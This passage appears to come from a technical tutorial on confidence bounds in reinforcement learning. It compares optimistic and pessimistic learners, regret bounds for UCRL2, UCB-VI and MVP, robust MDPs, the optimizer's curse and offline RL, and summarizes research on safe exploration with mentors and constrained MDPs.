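For the technician this comes to 2 × (0.148 + 0.9 × 0.740), or about 1.63, which is too large to restrict a value between 0 and 1. An action with a wide interval gets a high upper value, so the upper-bound policy tends to lead to the places where this sum is large.

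A longer process has more widths to add. Suppose a job has five steps in a row, each of which succeeded in 90 of 100 records, and the width is still 0.148 for each step. The estimated chance of finishing the job is 0.59. The lower value, calculated backward from the last step, falls from 0.752 to 0.529, 0.328 and 0.147, and reaches zero at the first step.

Discounting limits the sum, but less and less as γ approaches 1. If every width on the path equals w, they add up to w/(1−γ). The Hoeffding width is itself proportional to 1/(1−γ), so the sum grows as 1/(1−γ)². For 400 records of each state and action and δ′ = 0.025:

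| γ | Highest possible value | Width of one backup | Sum of widths | Records needed for a sum of 10 percent of the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.148 | 0.296 | 880 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.740 | 7.40 | 21,900 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.40 | 740 | 2.19 million |

At γ = 0.99, the sum is more than seven times the highest possible value, so the lower value would be zero and the upper value 100. These figures leave out the extra width needed to cover many states at once, which would make them worse.

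Widths based on the observed variance grow more slowly. The total reward never exceeds 1/(1−γ), so values cannot vary across their whole range at every step of a long path. Chen and colleagues show that, with enough data, the discounted sum of the variances along the best policy's path is at most on the order of 1/(1−γ)², whereas limiting each variance separately would allow 1/(1−γ)³. The sum of the standard deviations then grows as 1/(1−γ)^1.5, and so does the main part of the widths. At γ = 0.99, that is a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000.

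### Sets of plausible models

Another way to build the bounds is to put the uncertainty into the transition probabilities. For each state and action, the learner keeps a set C(s,a) of all the distributions over next states that are plausible given the data. Each backup then uses the worst or the best distribution in the set:

L(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − w_r(s,a) + γ min over p in C(s,a) of Σ p(s′) L(s′)

U(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + w_r(s,a) + γ max over p in C(s,a) of Σ p(s′) U(s′)

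Here w_r is the width for the average reward alone. Hashemzadeh, Hosseini and Nili Ahmadabadi (2017) compute both values this way in *Exploiting generalization in the subspaces for faster model-based learning*.

The idea is older than most of the statistical theory. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 1997) uses bounded-parameter decision processes, in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit. These limits can come from sampling, or from merging similar states whose probabilities may differ slightly.

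Finding the worst distribution takes little computation. Suppose three next states have current values of 0, 5 and 10, and their probabilities lie in [0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.3, 0.6]. The learner first gives each state its minimum probability, which uses 0.6 of the total. It then adds the remaining 0.4, starting with the lowest-valued state and moving to the next when a state reaches its maximum. The resulting probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, with an average value of 5.0. Starting with the highest-valued state instead gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 7.5.

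The order of the states depends on values that the learner is still computing. Dean and colleagues therefore order the states by their current estimated values, do one round of backups, and reorder the states. They prove that this procedure, interval value iteration, converges to lower and upper bounds on the best value over all processes within the limits.

Hashemzadeh and colleagues define the set by its total distance from the estimated distribution. The absolute differences between the two distributions, added over all m possible next states, may be at most

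ε = √( 2 ln((2^m − 2)/δ′) / n )

The worst distribution moves up to ε/2 of the probability from the highest-valued next states to the lowest-valued one. The limit is half of ε because moved probability counts twice in the distance, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. Hashemzadeh and colleagues note that the online algorithms UCRL2 and model-based interval estimation use the same procedure. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, proved that model-based interval estimation learns efficiently. Earlier attempts to extend interval estimation beyond slot-machine problems, which have no states, relied on normal distributions and had no formal results.

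Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005), and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), developed the worst-case theory for more general sets. A central condition is rectangularity, which means that choosing a distribution for one state and action does not restrict the choice for any other. The learner can then find the worst case one backup at a time. The worst choices for the final table together make up a single plausible model, and L is the best value that any policy achieves in it. The drawback is that this model is wrong in the most harmful way everywhere at once, which is much less likely than a harmful error in one place.

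The software package *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) computes worst-case and best-case values for processes with intervals on the transition probabilities. The term "interval value iteration" also has another meaning. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), both the lower and the upper recursion use the worst distribution, so the two values enclose a single worst-case value. The gap between them measures how far the computation is from finishing.

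### Comparing the two constructions

If the true distribution is in the set, the worst-case backup is at most the true backup for every table at once. The learner can then use tables computed from the same data, without sample splitting or a leave-one-out argument. The ordering proof needs no changes.

The set can also give tighter values. When an action has only two possible next states, a distance of ε allows the probability of either to change by exactly the Hoeffding width. The chance of opening the unit is then at least 0.752, and the lower value of the technician's job is 0.752 × 0.626, or 0.471. The simple penalty gave 0.415, which is lower than any combination of success rates within the intervals could produce, because it used a width for values between 0 and 1 when the value at the choice was only 0.626. Scaling the width to that smaller range would also give 0.471. The difference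 is larger in the five-step job, where the set gives 0.752⁵, or 0.24, and the penalty gave zero.

With many next states, the comparison can go the other way. For 64 next states, 400 records and δ′ = 0.025, ε/2 is 0.245, so a worst-case backup can be up to 0.245 lower than the estimate if the next-state values span the range from 0 to 1. The leave-one-out width for the same data was 0.119. The set is wide for the same reason as the interval that covers all possible value tables. But if every possible next state has a value between 6.0 and 6.4, the worst distribution lowers the average by at most 0.245 × 0.4, or about 0.1. A penalty based on the full range of values would be much larger.

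The simple penalty takes less computation. A Hoeffding width depends only on the count, so the learner can calculate it once, subtract it from the reward and run ordinary value iteration. With a set, the learner has to re-sort the states in every round and find a new distribution for every state and action. That distribution may have to give probability to next states that never occurred in the data, so the learner can't limit the computation to the recorded ones.

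An online learner repeats the extra computation each time it updates its model and solves it again. Strehl and Littman analyze a variant of their algorithm that replaces the set with a bonus added to each backup. They prove that this variant learns efficiently too, and they recommend it because it is simpler and takes less computation. They also describe modified algorithms that don't solve the whole model at every step and, in theory, need about the same amount of experience.

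### When the penalty depends on the values

A discounted recursion has to converge to a single table, and it will if the modified operator is still a contraction. The Hoeffding penalty preserves contraction because it subtracts the same width from the backups of any two tables. This leaves the difference between the backups unchanged, and clipping cannot increase it.

For sets of models, the contraction follows from two facts. First, raising a next state's value cannot lower any of the averages in the set, so it cannot lower the smallest. Second, adding a constant c to every value raises every average by c, so the backup rises by exactly γc. If two tables differ by at most c, the first is everywhere at most the second plus c, so its backups are at most the second table's backups plus γc. The same holds with the tables exchanged, so the two tables' backups differ by at most γc.

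A penalty based on the variance can fail the first test. Suppose that 1 of 100 records led to state x and the other 99 led to a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, raising the value of x from 0 to 10 raises the average discounted value by 0.09. It also increases the variance, which raises the variance term of the empirical Bernstein width by about 0.3. The lower bound on the backup therefore falls by about 0.2, even though a next state has become better. This operator isn't monotone, so the argument above no longer shows that it contracts.

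Li and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a modified penalty avoids the problem if γ is at least ½. In the version that Chen and colleagues present, the main part is

max{ √( κ Var(V) / n ), 2κ / ((1−γ)n) }

where κ is a constant times a logarithm and Var(V) is the variance of the next-state values under the estimated distribution. The ordinary empirical Bernstein width adds its two parts together. Here the learner takes the larger of the two, so the variance matters only when it is big enough. In the example, with κ set to match the earlier width, the second part is about 2.03 and the first about 0.3. The penalty therefore stays at 2.03 when the value of x rises, and the backup goes up as it should.

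When the variance part is larger, a small rise in V(s′) increases the penalty by at most ½P̂(s′) times that rise. It also increases the discounted average by γP̂(s′) times the rise, which is enough to offset the increase in the penalty when γ is at least ½, so the operator is monotone. Adding the same constant to every value leaves the variance unchanged, which gives the second fact, and the contraction follows as before.

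Other kinds of pessimism need the same check. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) describes a backup that draws N models at random from a belief about the process and uses the k-th lowest of their N average next-state values. This is less severe than taking the worst model in a set. The paper proves separately that the operator contracts.

Monotonicity also guides the choice of starting table. Chen and colleagues start the lower recursion from a table of zeros, so every round stays at or below the final table. Stopping early makes the lower value slightly too low, which is safe for a lower bound. At γ = 0.9, 66 rounds bring it within 0.01 of the final table. An upper recursion with the same properties should start from the highest possible value, 1/(1−γ), so that stopping early leaves it too high.

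## Why do learners that can collect new data act on the upper bound?

In the technician's case, the upper-bound learner chose the rare action because its success rate could have been as high as 1, and earned 0.27 per job instead of 0.63. For a single job, that is a loss. But if hundreds of jobs remain and the learner records every result, failures of the rare action lower its upper bound, and the learner stops choosing it after a limited number of them.

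### How a high upper bound corrects itself

If every interval contains the true backup, the best action's upper bound is at least its true value. The learner picks the action with the highest upper bound, so that bound is also at least the best action's true value. If the chosen action's true value is close to its upper bound, the action is nearly the best one and the learner loses little. If its true value is far below the upper bound, the interval must be wide, so the data contain few records of that action. Taking the action adds a record and narrows the interval. A learner with fixed data gets no new records, so the error remains.

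Take the choice between the routine and the rare action by itself, and suppose their true success rates are 0.70 and 0.30. The rare action starts with an upper bound of 1 and the routine action with 0.774, so the learner tries the rare action first. If its further tries succeed at the true rate, the figures develop like this:

| Tries of the rare action in all | Estimated backup | Width | Upper bound |
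|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.740 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.525 | 0.523 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.450 | 0.427 | 0.877 |
| 16 | 0.413 | 0.370 | 0.783 |
| 17 | 0.406 | 0.359 | 0.765 |

After 17 tries in all, the upper bound is below 0.774 and the learner switches to the routine action. The 13 extra tries reduced the learner's reward by an average of 0.40 each, or about 5.2 in total.

The learner may still switch back to the rare action, because the routine action's interval also narrows with use. After about 520 records, the routine action's upper bound drops below 0.765, so the learner tries the rare action again. With these interval widths, it stops after 22 tries in all, because the rare action's upper bound is then 0.697 and the routine action's stays above 0.70. The total loss is about 7.2, however many jobs follow.

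A point-estimate learner can also make the opposite error and never correct it. Suppose the rare action had failed in three of its first four tries, although its true success rate was 0.90. The learner would estimate the rate at 0.25, never try the action again, and lose 0.20 on every later job. A lower-bound learner would make the same mistake. An upper-bound learner would try the action again, because the upper bound would be 0.99.

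The interval widths in the table are for a number of tries fixed in advance, but an online learner's intervals must hold at every time. Widening them to hold for any number of tries from 1 to 400 raises the routine action's upper bound to 0.814. The rare action then needs 27 tries in all before its upper bound falls below that, and the 23 extra tries reduce total expected reward by about 9.2.

### The loss in one episode

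In a longer process, the learner plans with upper values computed backward from the last step. Suppose the process restarts after each episode of H steps, and the learner computes a new policy π from the upper values before every episode. The policy's suboptimality in an episode starting from state s₁ is V*(s₁) − V^π(s₁), and regret is the sum of these differences over all K episodes.

If the intervals hold, U is never below V*, so the loss is at most U₁(s₁) − V₁^π(s₁). As shown earlier, this difference is at most twice the width for the action that π takes, plus the expected difference at the next state. Repeating the step until the end of the episode, where both values are zero, gives

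V*(s₁) − V^π(s₁) ≤ 2 E[w₁(s₁,a₁) + … + w_H(s_H,a_H)]

The expectation is over the states that the learner visits under π. A large loss is therefore possible only if the learner's expected path includes states and actions with wide intervals, and each visit adds a record for that state and action. For a lower-bound learner, the corresponding sum is over the states and actions that the best policy visits. The learner may never visit them, so its new data need not reduce the sum.

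### How the losses add up

A Hoeffding width shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has taken a given action in a given state. Over N such visits, the widths add up to at most 2√N times the width after the first visit, because 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N. After 10,000 visits, the total is at most 200 times that first width.

With S states, A actions and separate records for each of the H steps, there are SAH counts, and K episodes make KH visits. The sum of the widths is largest when the visits are spread evenly, K/(SA) to each count. If rewards per step lie between 0 and 1, each width also contains a factor of up to H for the range of the values. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is then at most

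SAH × H × √(K/(SA)) = H²√(SAK)

So four times as many episodes at most double this bound on the total loss, and the average loss per episode falls by half.

Variance-based widths improve the dependence on H. Chen and colleagues separate the sum of terms √(variance/n) into two parts with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

Σ √(variance/n) ≤ √(Σ 1/n) × √(Σ variance)

For a single count, the sum of 1/n grows logarithmically, so the SAH counts together contribute about SAH. The variances along one episode add up, in expectation, to the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most H² because the total lies between 0 and H. Over K episodes, the bound becomes √(SAH × KH²), or √(SAH³K). For episodes of 100 steps, this is a tenth of the Hoeffding bound.

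### From slot machines to processes with states

Acting on the upper confidence bound began as a method for the multi-armed bandit, a decision problem with actions but no changing state, such as choosing among slot machines with unknown payout rates. Thompson formulated the problem in 1933, and Lai and Robbins proposed the method in 1985.

Chen and colleagues prove the result for rewards with normally distributed noise. If the intervals contain the true average rewards, the learner takes a worse action only while Δ, the difference in average reward between the best action and that one, is at most twice the worse action's width. For the technician, Δ is 0.40, so the width must be at least 0.20. The simple width stays that large only up to 54 records, and the wider one up to 129.

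In general, the number of tries is of order 1/Δ² and each try loses Δ, so the total loss from that action is of order 1/Δ. The learner soon stops taking an action that is much worse than the best. It may take an almost equally good action very often, but it loses little each time. For A actions and T rounds, Chen and colleagues show that the expected regret is at most 8√(AT ln(T²/δ)), however much the actions differ. No method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

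UCRL2, which Jaksch and colleagues published in 2010, brought the idea to processes with states. It works in three steps:

1. It builds a set of models that are plausible given the data.
2. It finds the policy with the highest average reward in any model of the set.
3. It follows this policy until the number of visits to some state and action has doubled, and then starts again.

UCRL2 learns in one unbroken run of T steps, so its regret depends on how long it takes to get from one state to another. The diameter D is the expected time the fastest policy takes to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. The regret of UCRL2 is of order DS√(AT), while the best known lower bound for any algorithm is of order √(DSAT). Tossou and colleagues closed this gap, up to logarithms, with UCRL-V, which uses their variance-based intervals and recalculates its policy once the visit counts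 have doubled on average. But its regret bound has a leading constant of 1,024, so T must exceed a million times DSA before the bound drops below T, the largest regret possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

UCB-VI, introduced by Azar and colleagues in 2017, applies optimism to the backups instead of the model. Before each episode, it computes the upper recursion described earlier by adding a width to every estimated backup. With variance-based widths, its regret is of order √(SAH³K) + S²AH³.

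The extra term S²AH³ appears because the proof replaces U, which depends on the records, with the fixed table V* and bounds the difference separately. With little data this difference is large, so the proof gives the best rate only after about S³AH³ episodes. With 64 states, two actions and ten steps, that is more than 500 million episodes.

A closely related algorithm, Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP), removes this delay. It updates the estimated transitions for a state and action only when their count reaches a power of two, and uses only the latest batch of records. Each count therefore triggers at most ten updates in 1,000 episodes. If the counts were known in advance, the estimates for one step would be independent of the values for the next, because the two come from records of different steps. But the counts depend on the data, so the proof uses a union bound over every way they could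 develop. The doubling rule keeps the number of possibilities small enough for a useful bound, whereas updating after each episode would create far too many.

Zhang and colleagues proposed MVP in 2021 and later proved that its regret is optimal, up to logarithms, for any number of episodes. In the example with 64 states, the bound improves on the trivial one after about 1,280 episodes instead of 500 million. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, and one factor in the proof is 40,000 multiplied by logarithms.

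| Algorithm | Setting | Regret, ignoring logarithms | Best possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-bound bandit | T rounds | √(AT) | √(AT) |
| UCRL2 | One run of T steps | DS√(AT) | √(DSAT) |
| UCRL-V | One run of T steps | √(DSAT) | √(DSAT) |
| UCB-VI | K episodes of H steps | √(SAH³K) + S²AH³ | √(SAH³K) or HK, whichever is smaller |
| MVP | K episodes of H steps | √(SAH³K) or HK, whichever is smaller | √(SAH³K) or HK, whichever is smaller |

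It's unclear whether UCB-VI learns more slowly than MVP. Chen and colleagues point out that the delay may come from the proof, since nobody has shown a lower bound for UCB-VI itself. They also leave open whether any algorithm can be optimal at every sample size when rewards are discounted or when all steps share the same transition probabilities.

A small regret also gives a good single policy. If the learner picks one of its K policies at random, the expected suboptimality is the regret divided by K. About SAH³/ε² episodes therefore suffice to get within ε of the best value, again ignoring logarithms. A learner with a simulator needs the same order of data in the worst case, even though an online learner has to reach each state by acting.

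### When a mistake cannot be undone

These results assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes. When learning is split into episodes, a disaster can lose at most one episode's reward, and in a single continuing run, a finite diameter means the learner can get back from any state. Neither is true if an action can permanently destroy the equipment or kill a patient.

Suppose each try of the technician's rare action also had a 5 percent chance of permanently destroying the workshop. The 13 extra tries would then have a 49 percent chance of destroying it. The record of that loss would be the most informative, but the technician would have no later jobs in which to use it.

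*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes this risk for autonomous systems generally, and adds that planned exploration may be more dangerous than random actions. An optimistic learner can deliberately take many steps into a hazardous region because it knows little about that region, while a random learner may enter by chance and leave again.

No exploration method can guarantee a small regret in every process of this kind. A learner might face two doors that look the same, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. Whatever rule it follows, there is an arrangement of the doors in which it chooses wrongly with a probability of at least one half, and its expected loss then grows with every step. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, cite such traps as the reason regret bounds are impossible in general environments.

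A weaker goal is that the agent should eventually do as well as it still can from wherever it is. An agent that has fallen into a trap can meet this standard, because nothing better is open to it. Even so, the goal is dangerous, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved. Their theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The agent's value approaches the best achievable value in every environment that a computer could simulate, with probability 1.
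- In the true environment, the agent's value doesn't approach that of receiving the maximum reward forever.

Under these assumptions, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or without any recurring, recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has such opportunities.

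Suppose the agent gives up some course of action after 50 tries. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st try. An agent that gave up would fall short of the best value there, and the guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent has to keep trying. The second assumption is necessary because an agent that already receives almost the maximum has almost nothing to gain from another try. If a course of action has at least some fixed probability of destroying the agent each time, repeating it forever is certain to destroy the agent.

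The theorem gives no date for the disaster, which could be very far off. It also applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, so it doesn't cover a learner with reliable knowledge of the hazards. The result isn't specific to upper bounds either. Cohen and colleagues note that upper-bound methods have no obvious extension to such general environments, and the agents they review explore in other ways, for example by sampling a model from their beliefs and acting as if it were true. But the danger comes from the same reasoning as in optimism, that one more try might show an action to be the best.

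An agent that weighs possible gains by their probabilities may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action either never gives a reward or gives 1 every time from some unknown step onward. The agent initially believes there is a probability of 1/2 that the second action never gives a reward and 1/4 that it does so from the start. With γ = 0.9, and values scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, a single try at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying. If the agent tries at step 100 and receives nothing, the probability that the action never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up. It may miss a better reward forever, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given their theorem.

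### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that explores only by letting a mentor choose the action, which it does more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. The mentor must be safe but need not be an expert. When tested in a simple environment with irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than both its weak mentor and the existing exploring agents.

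Cohen and Hutter combine a mentor with pessimism. Their agent keeps the models of the world that are most probable given its experience, adding them in order until they cover a share β of the total probability. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. An earlier optimistic agent by Sunehag and Hutter instead used the best model in a set, to encourage exploration.

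The pessimistic agent defers to the mentor if its own worst-case value is zero, or if the mentor could do clearly better under a random draw from the agent's beliefs. The proofs assume that the agent considers the true environment and the mentor's policy among the possibilities, and that the rewards it actually receives always exceed some positive minimum. Under these assumptions, the agent asks for help less and less often, and its value approaches or exceeds the mentor's.

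The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E that is simple enough to compute, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

The term w(μ) is the agent's initial probability for the true model μ. The constant c_E relates w(μ) to the probability of a second model, which matches μ except that all rewards are zero once E has happened. Until E happens, both models predict the same data, so their relative probability stays fixed. If β is high enough, the second model remains in the agent's set, so causing E has a worst-case value of zero even if the agent has no description of the disaster.

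The required pessimism can be extreme. If w(μ) is 1 percent and the second model is a thousandth as likely as the true one, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires β = 0.9999999. A long initial period under the mentor can help by raising the probability of the true model. The agent can be computed only with very simple sets of models, and the performance result gives no rate of learning.

A pessimistic agent can still do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and another with reward 0.5. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

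Stronger results are possible when the number of states is finite and the agent observes them fully. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent by Kosoy that takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there. Its regret stays finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. In a complex world, the agent may never see the same state twice, so this rule would allow it almost no actions.

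### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

If the designer can measure the harm, the learner can treat it separately from the reward. In a constrained decision process, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and a policy's expected total cost per episode must not exceed a limit τ. The learner uses an upper bound for both quantities. This is optimistic for reward but pessimistic for cost, because the learner accepts a policy only if the upper bound on its cost is within the limit. The learner explores only among accepted policies, all of which are safe if the intervals hold.

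At first, the cost intervals are so wide that almost no policy passes the test. OptPess-LP, the algorithm in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), therefore starts from a policy that is already known to be safe, with an expected cost c⁰ below τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never violates the constraint. The main part of its regret is of order

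H³√(S³AK) / (τ − c⁰)

The margin τ − c⁰ affects how much reward the learner loses to error in its cost bound. Suppose the upper bound overstates the cost of the best policy by e. The learner can still pass the test if it follows the safe policy in a share e/(τ − c⁰) of episodes and the best policy in the rest. Each episode with the safe policy may lose up to H in reward, so halving the margin can double the loss.

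The DOPE+ algorithm in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) uses tighter bounds and reduces the regret by a factor of √(HS), also without violating the constraint. If the margin is of order H, its regret is within a factor of about √S of the best possible rate. In a test with three states and 200,000 episodes of 30 steps, DOPE+ had lower regret than its predecessor, DOPE, and neither violated the constraint.

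A limit on expected cost still allows some episodes to exceed it. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, study a stricter version in which the learner must not exceed its budget in any episode. Their algorithm is optimistic about reward and also keeps a pessimistic value estimate to calculate tighter widths.

All these constraint methods learn over repeated episodes, so they suit harms that the learner can measure and that don't stop it from learning, such as wear on a machine or energy use above a target. If one bad episode would end learning, the expected cost has to include that loss from the start, and someone must already have a policy that avoids it.

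## Why does acting on the upper bound fail when the data are fixed?

A learner that acts on the upper bound has a loss of at most twice the sum of the confidence widths along its own path. Online, those widths shrink as the learner adds records, but with fixed data they stay the same. The learner may therefore choose a policy that leads through the states and actions with the fewest records, and never change it.

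The technician lost about 7.2 successful jobs in total while learning online that the rare action is worse. Suppose instead that the technician must use the existing records to write a permanent instruction for a workshop. If the instruction names the rare action, the workshop loses, on average, 400 successes in every thousand jobs. The workshop will notice the failures, but the technician can no longer change the instruction.

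### The same choice over many data sets

In the example so far, the rare action has succeeded in three of four tries. If its true success rate is 0.30, a result at least that good occurs only about 8 percent of the time, so the example might look like bad luck. Going through every possible result of the four tries shows how often each learner goes wrong. The true success rates are again 0.70 for the routine action and 0.30 for the rare one. The routine action's estimate can be treated as fixed at 0.70 because, with 400 records, it is rarely off by more than a few hundredths.

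| Result | Probability | Lower bound | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare action, 0 of 4 | 24.0% | 0 | 0 | 0.740 |
| Rare action, 1 of 4 | 41.2% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.990 |
| Rare action, 2 of 4 | 26.5% | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Rare action, 3 of 4 | 7.6% | 0.010 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Rare action, 4 of 4 | 0.8% | 0.260 | 1 | 1 |
| Routine action, 280 of 400 | | 0.626 | 0.70 | 0.774 |

The upper-bound learner needs one success in four tries to prefer the rare action, and the point-estimate learner needs three. The lower-bound learner never chooses it, because even four successes in four tries give a lower bound of 0.260.

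| Learner | Data sets in which it picks the rare action | Average loss per job | Average predicted value minus true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-bound | 76% | 0.304 | +0.546 |
| Point-estimate | 8% | 0.033 | +0.040 |
| Lower-bound | 0% | 0 | −0.074 |

Both intervals contain the true success rates in all of these data sets, so a smaller failure probability δ would widen the intervals without helping.

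More records of the routine action, which is the better one, make the problem worse because they lower its upper bound. Beyond about 1,400 records, that bound falls below 0.740, the rare action's upper bound after four failures in four tries, so the upper-bound learner picks the rare action even when every try of it has failed.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

The point-estimate learner adds no width, and each of its estimates is right on average. It still overestimates the value of the action it picks, by 0.040 on average in the table. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) goes through their examples. In the simplest one, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each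 estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. That average rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

The proof works for any number of options. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option with the highest true value. The estimate of a is at least as high as that of b, while the true value of a is at most that of b. So a's error, its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as b's. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the data, so b's error averages zero. The average error for a therefore can't be negative, and it is positive whenever noise in the estimates can change which option has the highest estimate.

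The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values get further apart, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction explaining that an error in the original simulation had made the overestimate look too small. If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73 percent of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as first reported. At two standard deviations apart, the decision maker picks the best one 92 percent of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.21 instead of 0.05.

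Estimation errors do less harm when the options share them than when they are independent. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the decision maker then picks an option whose estimate is too high. If the two errors are always identical, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, so its average error is zero. In a Bellman backup, two actions that lead to the same next states share any error in those states' values. But each action's rewards and transitions are estimated from its own records, and the errors in those estimates are largely independent.

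A backup also passes the highest estimate on to earlier steps, so the overestimates add up. Suppose a job has five steps with three equally good actions at each, and every estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimated total for a plan chosen in advance would be right on average. The largest of three such errors averages about 0.85, so a learner that takes the highest estimate at every step overestimates the total by about 5 × 0.85, or 4.25, on average.

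If all estimates are equally reliable, the curse mainly makes the forecast too high. Choosing the option with the highest estimate is still sensible when nothing else distinguishes the options, but the decision maker should expect a somewhat lower value than the estimate. When some options have less data than others, the curse also leads to worse choices, because a poorly known option is much more likely than a well-known one to get the highest estimate by luck.

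Smith and Winkler recommended combining each estimate with a prior belief about the true values, which pulls unreliable estimates further towards the average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a 2007 paper that also used such a Bayesian method. In the technician's case, suppose every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. After three successes in four tries, the expected rate for the rare action is 4/6, or 0.667. For the routine action it is 281/402, or 0.699, so the order of the two actions reverses. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior probabilities, and it is often unclear where they should come from.

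### Three parts of the loss

A learner's loss depends on its errors about the policy it chooses and on its errors about the best policy. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, separate the two. Let Q be the learner's final table of action values, whether these are upper bounds, lower bounds or plain estimates, and let V be the state values that go with it. Define the error as the true backup minus the table's entry:

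e_h(s,a) = (BV_{h+1})(s,a) − Q_h(s,a)

A negative error means that the table is too high. For a learner that follows policy π, with each sum running over the H steps, the suboptimality is exactly

−Σ E_π[e_h(s_h,a_h)] + Σ E_π*[e_h(s_h,a_h)] + Σ E_π*[Q_h(s_h,π*(s_h)) − Q_h(s_h,π(s_h))]

The first sum, which Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation, measures how much the table overestimates along the path the learner will take. The second sum, intrinsic uncertainty, measures how much the table underestimates along the best policy's path. The last sum, the optimization error, is never positive if the learner picks the highest entry in every state.

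In the data set with three successes in four tries, the technician's loss divides up like this:

| Learner | Choice | Spurious correlation | Intrinsic uncertainty | Optimization error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-bound | Rare | 0.700 | −0.074 | −0.226 | 0.40 |
| Point-estimate | Rare | 0.450 | 0 | −0.050 | 0.40 |
| Lower-bound | Routine | −0.074 | 0.074 | 0 | 0 |

When the intervals hold, an upper-bound table is nowhere below the true backup, so intrinsic uncertainty can't add to the loss. Optimization error can't add to it either, so an upper-bound learner's whole loss comes from spurious correlation. A lower-bound learner removes this part, and its loss depends on how well the data cover the best policy.

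The policy and the errors are connected only because they come from the same data. If someone picked an action without looking at the data, errors that average zero for each action would also average zero for the chosen one. But a learner that looks at the data tends to pick actions whose values it overestimates.

Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step problem in which the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1, so an average of n records has a standard deviation of 1/√n. Suppose nine actions are worth 0 and have 10,000 records each, while a tenth is worth −0.5 and has one record. The highest estimate among the nine good actions is typically about 0.015. The tenth action's single record exceeds this in about 30 percent of data sets, and a point-estimate learner then picks the only bad action. If the tenth action also had 10,000 records, this would practically never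 happen.

### One large overestimate is enough

Buckman and colleagues prove a similar result for any decision maker who picks the option with the highest score. Let f(x) be the true value of policy x, and g(x) the learner's value for it. Write x* for the truly best policy and x̂ for the one with the highest g. Then

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − g(x)] } + max over x of { g(x) − f(x) }

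To see why, take any policy x and write the loss as a sum of four differences:

[f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − g(x)] + [g(x) − g(x̂)] + [g(x̂) − f(x̂)]

The difference g(x) − g(x̂) is never positive, because x̂ has the highest score. The overestimate of the chosen policy, g(x̂) − f(x̂), is at most the largest overestimate of any policy. The resulting bound holds for every x, including the x that makes it smallest. For a single decision, setting x = x* makes the first difference zero, and the other three are then the parts that Jin and colleagues describe.

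The minimum in the bound is small if at least one good policy's value isn't underestimated by much, but the maximum is small only if no policy's value is overestimated by much.

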